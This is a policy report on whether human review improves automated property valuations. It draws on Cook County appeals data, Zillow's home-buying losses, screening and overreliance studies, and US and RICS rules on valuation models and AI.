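Analysts at the Cook County Assessor's Office still review the values after the model has run. Under the office's policy for this stage, *Desk Review*, they are to look for anomalies. The policy also sets out when they may change a value and who must approve the change. It would be useful to know whether these changes bring values closer to later sale prices.

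Cook County's public data don't directly show whether people's changes make valuations better. The Board of Review links to a public table that lists three values for each property: the one the assessor mailed to the owner, the one the assessor certified after appeals, and the board's final one. The differences between them show how appeals changed the valuation. But the mailed value already includes the analysts' changes, and the table has no column for the model's own estimate, like the "first pass values" that the Cook County Assessor's Office released in 2019.

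An outsider could still run an approximate test by rerunning the published model for the third of the county reassessed in a given year, since in other years the mailed value is normally just the previous final value. They would then list the homes whose mailed value differs from the rerun, wait for some to sell, and check which figure was closer to the sale price. If analysts changed one value in 20, that would be about 18,000 homes, and perhaps 700 of them would sell within a year. That is enough to detect a substantial improvement or decline in accuracy overall, though not in each neighborhood.

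The result would have two weaknesses. First, some mismatches would come from corrected records rather than an analyst's judgment, as described in the section on open code. Second, if a home was already for sale when an analyst reviewed it, the analyst could have looked up the listing online. A change that brought the home's value closer to the price would then be weak evidence of how well the analyst judges other homes.

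### The treasurer's study of appeals

Maria Pappas, the county treasurer, whose office sends out the tax bills, examined more than two million appeals from 2021 to 2023 in *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025). Her study compared each actual bill with an estimate of what it would have been without the appeals. Appeals saved businesses about $3.3 billion and cost homeowners $1.9 billion, adding 6.9 percent to their bills. (The match with Berry's $1.9 billion is a coincidence.) The other $1.4 billion that businesses saved would have gone to special development districts, and nobody else had to make it up.

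Homeowners pay more tax when a business wins an appeal because most local governments need to raise a fixed sum. Suppose homes and businesses each make up half of the tax base, and appeals cut the businesses' assessed value by 20 percent. Homes then make up 50/90 of the tax base instead of half, so their tax rises by 11 percent even though their own values have not changed.

Most of this concerns commercial property, which Cook County's published residential model does not value. Businesses, including owners of apartment buildings with seven or more units, won nearly $25.5 billion in reductions to their assessed values, while homeowners won only $2.8 billion. So we can't tell from the $1.9 billion whether people improve or worsen the residential model's estimates, though it does show how much money can move after a model has produced its estimates.

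The study's findings about homes bear more directly on that question. Owners appealed 46 percent of their assessments in the areas with the highest incomes and 11 percent in the areas with the lowest. The rate was 36 percent in mostly white areas and 11 percent in mostly Black ones, and Pappas found a racial gap even among areas with similar incomes. Appeals of all kinds raised bills by 9.8 percent in the poorest areas and 5.2 percent in the richest. A lower appeal rate could be harmless if homes in the poorer areas had been valued correctly or too low. Many homes in lower-income parts of Chicago did receive lower initial values in 2021, but their owners still had to pay for the reductions that others won.

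### The Board of Review's account

The Cook County Board of Review, whose three commissioners are elected separately from the assessor, granted more than two thirds of the business reductions. The board denies that it shifts the tax burden. In its report for the 2024 tax year, it argues that its job is to correct the assessor's values and that a large reduction may simply mean the assessor's figure was far too high.

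Its main example is valuing a building from its income. An appraiser divides the yearly income by a capitalization rate, roughly the return an investor would demand. With an income of $81,000 and a rate of 10 percent, the building is worth $810,000. But the owner also pays property tax, which in this example is 5.29 percent of the building's value each year. With the same facts, adding the tax rate to the capitalization rate lowers the value by about $280,000, to about $530,000 ($81,000 divided by 0.1529).

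The board is right that this method is standard, and a county-commissioned study from December 2024 recommended it, but that doesn't show that the results were accurate. The same study compared commercial values with sale prices, and GlobeSt's *Cook County Wrestles Over CRE Property Valuations* (2025) reports that the board's values tended to be too low, as were some of the assessor's. In the northern suburbs, final values for industrial property were typically two thirds of market value, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment* (2026).

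The board's changes to home values are small. The board says it cut Chicago's appealed residential values by about 2.8 percent in 2024. *Chicago Homeowners See Tax Burden Increase After Appeals Conclude*, by the Cook County Assessor's Office, reports a cut of about 1 percent across all homes, appealed or not, compared with 17 percent for commercial property. As a result, homeowners' share of the city's tax base rose from 49 to 54 percent.

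The two offices now share more data and have worked on a joint method for estimating tax expenses. When the northern suburbs were reassessed in 2025, board appeals cut commercial values by 14 percent, compared with 20 percent in 2022. Homeowners' share of the tax base rose from 66 to 68 percent during the cycle, compared with a rise from 63 to 67 percent in 2022. The Cook County Assessor's Office also sent detailed defenses of its values for 14 large properties, mostly data centers, and four of those properties got no reduction.

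This is encouraging because it suggests that many of the earlier cuts happened because two offices used different methods and data. But it covers only one part of the county in one cycle, and the assessor's office has a stake in this explanation. Homeowners' share there is also the highest since the office began tracking it in 2019. Patrick Hynes, who won the November election for assessor, had promised during the campaign to ease tensions with the board, as Quig reported in October.

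### Zillow's home-buying business

Unlike Cook County's assessor, Zillow lost money when its valuations were wrong. The company began buying homes to resell in 2018, using algorithms to help set its offers. In November 2021 it announced it would close the business, after writing down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

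Zillow employed pricing analysts and inspected homes before it bought them, although people often say that nobody checked its algorithm. In press reports from 2021 and a shareholder lawsuit, *Barua v. Zillow Group*, former employees described a drive to buy more homes, called Project Ketchup. They said managers restricted the analysts' freedom to correct the algorithm's prices and added money to those prices so that more owners would accept. Zillow has contested the lawsuit, so these remain allegations.

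If the accounts are right, people made the prices worse by adding money to meet a sales target, not because of anything about the houses. The extra money would also have worsened a problem for every home buyer of this kind, which is that owners can refuse offers. Suppose half of Zillow's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, and owners accept 30 percent of the high offers and 10 percent of the low ones. Three quarters of the homes Zillow buys will then be overpriced, and it will overpay by $10,000 on average, even though its offers are right on average.

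An analyst who noticed a bad roof could have prevented some of these purchases. It is less clear that analysts would have foreseen that autumn's slowdown in prices, which affected all the homes at once. Nobody has published the analysts' proposed prices alongside the algorithm's prices and the eventual resale prices, which would settle the question.

### New information and new opinions

The best reason to let people change a valuation is that they can see things that are missing from the records. An inspector may find a collapsed ceiling, or a new kitchen that the owner never reported, which would have changed the model's estimate if it had been in the data. To correct the value, the inspector only needs to know what a collapsed ceiling costs.

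A reviewer who looks at the same record and the same sales and feels that $300,000 is too high is in a different position. This is a new opinion, and how much it is worth depends on how good the reviewer is and how independent their errors are. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the reviewer's have *t*, and the correlation between them is *r*, the most accurate average of the two gives the reviewer's figure a weight of

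(*s*² − *rst*) ÷ (*s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*).

Suppose a model has errors of 10 percent and a reviewer has errors of 15 percent. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight for the reviewer is about 31 percent, and the weighted average is off by only 8.3 percent. A reviewer who relies on the same data as the model will tend to make the same mistakes, and once the correlation between their errors reaches two thirds, the best weight for the reviewer is zero. An override usually gives the reviewer a weight of 100 percent, which in this example raises the error from 10 to 15 percent even if the reviewer's opinion is independent.

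Most of the bad changes in this section were more like opinions or wishes than information. The Tucson agents were given the same facts but different listing prices. Cook County's old appeals often rested on uniformity, the argument that similar homes had lower values. Civic Consulting Alliance recommended that the assessor's office grant fewer reductions on that ground and concentrate on correcting factual errors. Opinion and information can be hard to separate, though. A reviewer who knows that buyers avoid a certain street may have information that never reached the model, but it is hard to tell from prejudice without sales to support it.

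Even true information can make a set of valuations less fair. Suppose half of the homes in a county are in worse condition than the model assumes and half are in better condition. Only owners of the worse homes have a reason to send photographs, since a photograph of a better home could raise its valuation. If wealthy owners send photographs four times as often as poor ones, every correction could be accurate, but poor owners of run-down houses would still pay part of the tax that their wealthier neighbors had rightly avoided.

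## How should review and sign-off be organised?

Reviewers improve a valuation when they find information the model didn't have, but this takes time, so an office with thousands of homes to value has to decide how to divide its reviewers' hours.

Suppose an office has 333 hours to review 10,000 valuations, or two minutes for each, and 500 of them are materially wrong. Reviewers correct 40 percent of the wrong ones, which fixes 200, but they also introduce errors into 2 percent of the 9,500 sound ones, which makes another 190 wrong. The review reduces the number of wrong valuations from 500 to 490.

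Now suppose that the office sends reviewers only the 2,000 valuations with the widest confidence ranges, and that these contain 300 of the errors. Reviewers can then spend ten minutes on each valuation in the same total hours.

| | Review all 10,000 | Review 2,000, same catch rate | Review 2,000, catch rate of 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per home | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors repaired | 200 | 120 | 180 |
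| New errors | 190 | 34 | 34 |
| Wrong valuations at the end | 490 | 414 | 354 |

The whole improvement in the middle column comes from not reviewing the other 8,000 homes. Reviewing them would have corrected 80 errors and introduced 156. At these rates, review corrects more errors than it introduces only if more than about 4.8 percent of the valuations are wrong. Among the 2,000 uncertain homes, 15 percent are wrong, compared with 2.5 percent among the rest.

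The 60 percent in the last column is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how much more a property reviewer catches in ten minutes than in two. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts that each contained one wrong financial figure. The reviewer caught 32 percent of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48 percent with three lookups and all of them with nine. But every error in that test was in a line the AI could look up. A property record may not mention a defect such as dry rot, so a reviewer could check every line and still miss it.

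### Three routes for a valuation

| Route | Homes that take it | Cost per home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic acceptance | Ordinary homes with a narrow range and no conflict between records | Almost nothing |
| Desk review | Homes with a wide range, two different floor areas on file or a large jump since the last valuation | Ten minutes |
| Inspection | Homes whose records can't settle the question, such as one with reported damage | About $100 |

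This system depends on how well the office can tell which valuations are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's. For 10,000 homes, that would be 960 more reviews. An office choosing between two AI systems should therefore compare how much review each one needs as well as their average errors.

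Range width will not reveal every bad valuation. A model might value an ordinary house at $300,000, with a narrow range of $280,000 to $320,000, on a street where 30 similar homes have sold in the past year. The records agree with each other, but a burst pipe has brought down the ceilings, and the house would sell for only $220,000. The records don't show the damage, so the range stays narrow and the office accepts the value automatically. A desk reviewer would probably have accepted it too. The office will find the error only if the owner reports the damage or someone happens to inspect the house.

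*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates two ways of choosing cases for review in the main US food benefit program. A risk score ranks households by how likely their payment is to be wrong, but the reviewer still has to search for the error. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy, such as a pay stub that doesn't match the wages on file. Under the main assumptions, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with flags.

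Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. In the simulation, checking a flag takes five minutes, 80 percent of flags are right, and reviewers fix 80 percent of the real errors they check. A reviewer therefore fixes about 7.7 errors in an hour of checking flags. Searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and finds an error, if there is one, half the time. If one part in ten contains an error, a reviewer fixes only 0.3 errors in an hour of searching. The advantage persisted when Chohlas-Wood varied these figures widely, but AI's ability to flag benefit errors this well is largely unproven.

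Flags also can't reveal income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the documents don't show that income. A risk score may still put such a household near the top of the list if similar households often leave out income. An assessor's office could give a higher risk score to old houses with no building permit in 30 years, even when their records look perfect.

### Evidence from breast screening

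The Swedish MASAI trial tested this kind of allocation in breast cancer screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent mammograms with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this system or to the standard two readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists using the system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44.2 percent less reading to do. Cancers that appear between screenings may be ones the readers missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12 percent fewer of these in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

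In a German mammography study of 461,818 women (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*), AI software tagged 57 percent of the examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them, for a median of 16 seconds. They spent 30 seconds on unclassified examinations and 99 seconds on those the software flagged as highly suspicious.

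In the group screened with AI support, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of these women for further tests, and nearly all of those recalls were false alarms. Each examination took a mean of 39 seconds to read, or about 84 hours of one radiologist's time for each cancer found. That much time may be justified to find a cancer, but it would be hard to justify to find a house that is overvalued by $20,000.

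The Swedish trial is better evidence that allocation works, because radiologists in the German study chose when to use the software and the software's maker took part in the research. Neither result transfers directly to valuation, because a property record often omits the feature that makes the value wrong, whereas a mammogram usually contains the evidence a radiologist needs. There seems to be no comparable trial for property.

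Sending people fewer cases may also make the work more bearable. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025). Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. These were four small workshops about how the work felt, and they didn't measure whether the preferred approach caught more errors.

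### Why accepted cases need a random sample

If reviewers see only uncertain valuations, the office learns nothing about errors among the other 8,000. It should also have reviewers check a random sample of those. Checking 400 for ten minutes each would take a fifth of the available hours and leave eight minutes for each uncertain home.

If the checks found ten errors, the office could estimate that 2.5 percent of the accepted valuations were wrong. With a sample of this size, the true number among the 8,000 could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 360. The estimate would also be too low if reviewers missed errors, so the office should inspect at least part of the sample in person. Similarly, in the US food benefit program, state administrators draw a random sample of households each month, and auditors interview them again, which can uncover income that doesn't appear in any document.

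The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that checking a sample of decisions usually finds errors after they have done harm and does nothing for people whose cases weren't picked. Unlike a lender that approves loans one at a time, a tax office can avoid the delay because it values thousands of homes before it mails any notices. If the sample reveals a problem in one neighborhood, the office can hold back all the notices there.

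### The reviewer's own estimate first

In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the model's formula were no longer at a disadvantage when they made their own estimates first. An office can use the same order by showing reviewers the record and some nearby sales, asking for a rough figure, and only then revealing the model's estimate. The German radiologists worked in a similar order. The software alerted them to a suspicious area only after they had judged the examination normal, and the alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

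*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people in these groups picked the right ingredient 27 percent of the time. People who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation did so 8 percent of the time, and people without AI did so 49 percent of the time.

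Across all the questions, however, people were no more accurate with the three designs than with the suggestion shown immediately. They also found the designs more complex. The experiment detected no clear difference between the three, so it doesn't show that making an estimate first works better than a delay.

The wording of a prompt also affects how much reviewers over-rely on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking participants to imagine changing a step was less effective, although they thought it was more helpful. Combining both kinds of question brought no clear benefit. An office should therefore test its prompts, not just ask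 reviewers which they prefer. For valuations, a prompt about assumptions might be "What does this figure assume about the condition of the house?"

Such prompts sometimes fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such prompts failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The prompts were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which prompts made automation bias worse or led doctors to tire of alerts. An office that uses prompts should limit them to the 2,000 uncertain homes, where reviewers have time to answer them.

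### Reasons for accepting and rejecting

Many systems ask for a reason only when the reviewer rejects an output, which may discourage rejection, as the typed corrections did in the emissions experiment. Requiring a reason for approval too would reduce this imbalance, but no experiment covered here has tested it. After a few hundred homes, reviewers may also start writing "looks fine" every time. Asking them to name the check they made, such as comparing the floor area with the building plans, would be more useful.

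The reason for an override should also determine what happens next. If the reviewer has found a factual error, the office should correct the record and run the model again. If the reviewer thinks the value is too high but has found no error, the office could move it only part of the way toward the reviewer's figure. With the 31 percent weight on the reviewer's figure from the earlier example, a model's estimate of $300,000 and a reviewer's figure of $260,000 would give a final value of about $288,000. An office would need its own data to set the weight.

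### Authority and targets

Reviewers need to be able to reject a value without fearing the consequences. The evidence for this comes from failures rather than experiments. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS.

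Targets can have the same effect. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

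A target for agreement with the model would be even worse, because reviewers could meet it by never objecting. An office can also learn little about the quality of its reviews from a high agreement rate. The EDPS cites an audit that found Spanish police followed the domestic-violence risk tool Viogén in 95 percent of cases. If the tool was right 95 percent of the time, perfect reviewers would have agreed with it just as often. A target for overrides would be no better, since reviewers could meet it by changing sound values.

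### A second reviewer who can't see the first opinion

For homes that are hard to value, an office could have two people review the same valuation. The EDPS describes two ways to do this. The second person can check the first one's decision, or each can decide without seeing the other's decision.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1,119,191 women in England to compare breast screening centers that hid the first radiologist's opinion from the second with centers that showed it. For women attending their first screening, when one radiologist wanted further tests, the other agreed 74.7 percent of the time if they could see that opinion and 69.8 percent if they couldn't. Of the women called back for further tests, 22.1 percent had cancer when the opinion was hidden, slightly more than the 20.6 percent when it was shown.

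The effect of seeing a colleague's opinion was modest. Differences between the centers probably explain some of the gap in recalls, because the first radiologist also recalled fewer women at centers where the second couldn't see the first opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research in which radiologists who couldn't see each other's opinions recalled more women and found more cancers. Hiding the opinion therefore seems to help, but its effect on recalls is unclear.

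Two property reviewers will almost never choose the same figure, so the office has to decide how large a difference matters. It could send a home to a third person if the two figures are more than 10 percent apart. If each reviewer independently catches 60 percent of errors, together they will catch 84 percent (1 − 0.4²). In practice the share will be lower, because both read the same record and will miss a collapsed ceiling if the record omits it. Using two reviewers doubles the hours, which would be wasteful for every home but could make sense for expensive or disputed ones.

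### Planting known errors

An office can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners find out at once whether they spotted the fake threat.

Planted errors may also help people catch real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for letters that rarely appeared among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding searches with a known target raised the share of real targets the students found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, without a clear increase in false alarms.

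In another experiment, the students looked for two letters, but for some of them all the extra searches contained the same one. Those students improved only at finding that letter. If an office planted only swapped digits, its reviewers might likewise improve at finding those but not at noticing other problems, such as a sale from parent to child. The planted errors should also include wrong floor areas, unsuitable comparable sales and values that ignore reported damage. Searching for a letter is much simpler than reviewing a valuation, so reviewers may not improve by the same amount.

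It is unclear how long such an effect lasts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise an AI that wrote computer programs. Participants readily spotted a faulty program when it visibly failed its checks, but were often confident even when they had missed a hidden fault. Earlier interviews with 12 AI users suggested that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but did not establish whether they continue to do so. An office could find out by planting errors throughout the year and comparing how many its reviewers catch just after learning of a miss with how many they catch several weeks later.

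Errors planted to test reviewers also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airport screeners said that some of the added images looked artificial or showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it. A reviewer who recognizes the test cases will do well on them and may still miss real errors.

In the example office, 100 planted errors would add about 17 hours of work. If reviewers caught 60 of them, their true catch rate for errors like these would probably be between 50 and 69 percent. The software has to restore the correct values before any notice goes out, so that no owner receives a notice containing a planted error.

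### What a sign-off should record

A sign-off should let someone who wasn't there see what the reviewer knew and did. The entries below are for the Ames house from the Cook County tutorial. The first estimate, living area and nearby sales come from the tutorial, and the rest is invented.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | 2026 final model, run 14 |
| Input record | 1,629 sq ft, built 1997, basement unfinished (the office's guess); copy saved on March 3 |
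| Model's estimate and range | $187,627; 90 percent range $158,000 to $218,000 |
| Reason for review | The basement entry is a guess with no source |
| Reviewer's first figure | $185,000, entered before seeing the model's |
| Checks made | Floor area matches the plans; nearby sales suggest $180,000 to $199,000 |
| Changes | Basement changed to finished, from the owner's dated photos; model run again |
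| Final value | $193,000 |
| Responsible person | J. Rivera, analyst, with authority to reject the value |

The saved copy matters because records change. Without it, if the office corrected the floor area next year, nobody could tell whether Rivera had overlooked a wrong figure or seen a different one.

A person should not sign individually for a home they never looked at. For the 8,000 automatically accepted values, a named manager should sign the rule used to accept them, along with the results of the random sample. If an accepted value turns out to be wrong, the office will ask whether the rule was sensible, and an analyst won't be blamed for an error they had no chance to find. The EDPS similarly recommends investigating why the system allowed a failure before blaming the person operating it.

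The office also needs to record who can do what. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a template that covers each person's authority, the rules for intervening and the reasons for each decision. They distinguish people who correct single outputs, people who look for patterns across many outputs, and people who enforce the law. In an assessor's office, these might be the analysts, the data team and a compliance officer. When Gaube and colleagues applied the template to a hiring system, they noticed that two people shared a duty and each might leave it to the other. They tried the template in four fields to see whether it was practical, but that doesn't show whether it prevents harm.

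### Scoring the model and the reviewer

The log becomes more useful when homes sell. The three homes below are invented.

| Home | Model | Reviewer's first figure | Final value | Sale price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $300,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $220,000 |
| B | $300,000 | $270,000 | $270,000 | $305,000 |
| C | $250,000 | $210,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |

For home A, the reviewer noticed damage and cut the error from 36 percent to 2 percent. For home B, the reviewer replaced a good estimate with a worse one. For home C, the reviewer's first figure was within 5 percent of the sale price, but the reviewer then accepted the model's estimate, which was 25 percent too high. If the office had logged only overrides and not first figures, it would have had no record of this mistake.

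The office can calculate the average error of the model's estimates, the reviewers' first figures and the final values for the same homes. If the final values are less accurate than the model's estimates, review is doing harm. If the first figures are more accurate than the final values, reviewers are deferring to the model too much. A single sale is weak evidence of either problem. The log should also note whether the home was already on the market, because a reviewer who had seen the asking price had an unfair advantage over the model.

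Small offices will not have enough sales to score each reviewer. If one home in 25 sells within a year, the 2,000 reviewed homes will produce about 80 sale prices. If reviewers changed one value in five, only about 16 of those prices will be for homes whose values they changed. The office can combine several years of sales to judge its review procedure as a whole and use planted errors to assess individual reviewers.

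To compare two procedures, such as reviews with and without a first estimate, the office should assign homes to them at random. Otherwise reviewers might use the more careful procedure on the harder homes and make it look worse than it is. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the law should require randomized trials of human oversight for high-risk systems, and that nobody should use a system in that form if reviewers couldn't prevent its biases. Valuation offices could run such trials more easily than most organisations, because later sale prices provide an independent check on the results.

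### When to stop

The office should decide in advance which results will make it change course, or it will always find a reason to wait another year. The US food benefit program has such a limit. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the benefit costs. A harsh penalty can have side effects, though. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the program to avoid the cost.

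A tax office could set limits such as these:

| Result | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Final values are less accurate than the model's over several hundred sales | Stop opinion-based overrides and keep factual corrections |
| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors of one type | Change the procedure or use another check for that type |
| At least 20 of 400 randomly chosen accepted values are wrong | Suspend automatic acceptance and look for the cause |
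| The model overvalues cheap homes, and review doesn't correct it | Stop using the model for those homes |

The limits have to allow for chance. If 2.5 percent of accepted values are wrong, a sample of 400 will reach a limit of 20 errors less than once in 200 times. If the true share has risen to 7.5 percent, the sample will reach that limit about 98 percent of the time. A limit of 12 errors would catch smaller problems but would often lead to suspending a system that was working normally.

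An organisation can stop using a model for some cases and keep it for the rest. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital suspends an AI tool only for the conditions where it has performed badly and reports the problem to the vendor. An assessor's office could keep its model for suburban bungalows while appraisers value old apartment buildings by hand. It needs those appraisers, or a simpler model, ready beforehand. Without a fallback, an office that has to mail its notices by a fixed date will probably keep using the model even if tests show it performs badly.

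## What do laws and professional standards require?

None of the rules in the table automatically binds a US tax office like Cook County's, so an assessor's office that plants errors, scores its reviewers and decides in advance when to suspend its model does so by choice. Laws and professional standards require some of these practices, but mostly from lenders, surveyors and companies that make automated decisions about people.

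| Rule | Data | Uncertainty | Testing | Human review | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US rule on AVMs | Guard against manipulation | "High level of confidence" in estimates | Random sample testing and reviews | None required for individual values | How much confidence is "high" |
| RICS standard on AI | Ask suppliers about accuracy and gaps | Write down concerns about reliability | Random samples of mass-produced outputs | A named surveyor accepts responsibility | Sample size and acceptable error rate |
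| International Valuation Standards, 2026 draft | State the sources of important data | State whether the value is a figure or a range | Quality controls; another valuer may review the work | A valuer's professional judgment | How much judgment is enough |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Relevant, representative training data | State the system's accuracy | Assessment before sale; automatic logs | People who can understand, override and stop the system | How to show that they catch errors |
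| GDPR, Article 22 | Nothing specific (other articles let people correct their data) | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | A person must step in on request after certain automated decisions | When a reviewer's role is more than a formality |

### The US rule on automated valuation models

Congress ordered quality controls for AVMs in the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Six federal agencies issued the final rule in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), and it took effect on October 1, 2025. Lenders must adopt policies and control systems designed to:

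1. give users "a high level of confidence" in the estimates;
2. stop anyone from tampering with the data;
3. try to prevent conflicts of interest;
4. test and review random samples of the estimates;
5. comply with nondiscrimination laws.

The first four come from the Act, and the agencies added the fifth. They argued that a biased model could do widespread harm because one model can value many homes. Small banks and credit unions objected that they can't see a vendor's data or formula, and make too few loans to test for bias. They have a point. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percent, and a credit union uses it for six homes a year in mostly Black neighborhoods. Even if the model undervalues homes there by 5 percent on average, the credit union can't tell that from chance with only six sales. The agencies replied that lenders remain responsible for their vendors'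 compliance, but may get help from the vendors or outside testers.

The rule covers mortgage originators, which are mainly lenders and brokers, and companies that package mortgages into securities. It applies when they use an AVM to help decide whether to make, change or end a mortgage on someone's main home. Mobile homes count, and so do business loans secured by the owner's home. The rule also applies to decisions to waive an appraisal, but Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac is responsible for complying in those cases, because it makes the decision using its own model, which the lender can't access.

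The rule on automated valuation models (AVMs) exempts several uses. Appraisers may use any AVM because they must be able to support their conclusions independently. The rule also doesn't cover lenders' use of models to monitor existing loans or check a completed valuation. RISMedia, a real estate news outlet, notes that consumer tools such as Zillow's Zestimate are exempt too.

Because the rule exempts checks on appraisals, a lender that uses a model to value a house at $300,000 must follow it, but a lender that uses the same model to check an appraiser's figure of $300,000 does not have to. The agencies reasoned that the appraisal determines the value and the check is a separate control. But a lender with a bad model may approve a bad appraisal because the two figures happen to agree. Some commenters on the proposal wanted the rule to cover such checks, partly so that lenders would catch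 discriminatory appraisals.

### Why the agencies set no number

Some commenters asked for standardized confidence scores and minimum testing standards. The agencies refused because they expected detailed requirements to become unmanageable as the technology changed, and because lenders differ in size and risk.

As a result, two lenders can read "a high level of confidence" differently. Suppose one accepts estimates with a forecast standard deviation of up to 10 percent, and the other accepts up to 20 percent, the limit Homebridge uses. If errors follow a bell curve, an estimate at the first lender's limit has a 68 percent chance of being within 10 percent of the sale price. At the second lender's limit, the chance is 38 percent. A bank examiner may think the second lender is careless, but the rule sets no numerical threshold for confidence and doesn't specify the size of the random sample.

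The rule gives borrowers no new right to an explanation. Under a separate regulation, applicants for a first mortgage on a home generally receive a copy of any written valuation, including one from an AVM, but the lender doesn't have to disclose the method. According to *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, the rule creates no penalties of its own. The agencies enforce it with their existing powers.

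### What changed in 2026

The agencies declined to write detailed requirements for the five controls and pointed lenders to existing guidance, including 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. The controls remained in place in 2026, but three of the six agencies replaced the 2011 guidance that April. The OCC, which regulates national banks, explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new version is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance excludes generative AI, and banks that don't follow it will face no supervisory criticism for that.

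The old guidance was not law either, and lenders still have to follow the AVM rule. But small banks now have less guidance on what counts as adequate testing, and examiners have less to cite.

There is also political pressure to use more models. President Trump's March 2026 executive order, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the agencies to consider expanding the use of alternative valuation models and AI valuation tools, and reducing appraisal requirements for low-risk loans. In August, three banking and housing finance groups asked regulators to raise the loan size below which a home needs no appraisal from $400,000 to $625,000, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). They also want the agencies to update their appraisal guidelines to match the new model guidance.

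Appraisers replied in a September coalition letter, published by the Appraisal Institute, that the threshold should be raised only with evidence that this would not create unacceptable risks. Below the threshold, lenders can use a simpler "evaluation", which often relies on an automated valuation model (AVM). The AVM rule covers models used in evaluations but not those used by appraisers, so raising the threshold would make the rule matter for many more homes.

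A House resolution would cancel the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's version of the rule. PRIA's bill tracker entry, *HJRES51*, lists no cosponsors or votes.

### The surveyors' standard on AI

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a London-based professional body with members worldwide, requires much more of individuals. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has been mandatory for members and regulated firms since March 9, 2026. It applies whenever an AI output has a material impact on a surveying service, for example when a surveyor relies on an AI summary of documents to write a report.

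A surveyor must decide whether such an output is reliable and record the decision in writing. The record must state the assumptions, the main concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the record and accept responsibility for using the output. For the Ames house, the surveyor might write that the estimate assumes an unfinished basement, that nobody has confirmed this, and that a photo could settle it. The surveyor might then conclude that the figure is good enough for a preliminary loan quote but not for the final loan.

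Firms must keep two further records. One lists each AI system, its purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review. The other is a register of risks such as bias and wrong outputs, which the firm must update at least every quarter. Before buying a system, a firm must ask the supplier in writing about the accuracy and diversity of the training data, and record any refusal to answer as a risk.

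The standard requires firms to tell clients in writing, before the work starts, when and why they will use AI. The contract must explain how to challenge the use of AI, how to seek redress and whether the client can opt out. But in a mortgage valuation the client is usually the lender. The borrower may lose the house because of a low valuation, yet the standard does not entitle them to any of this information.

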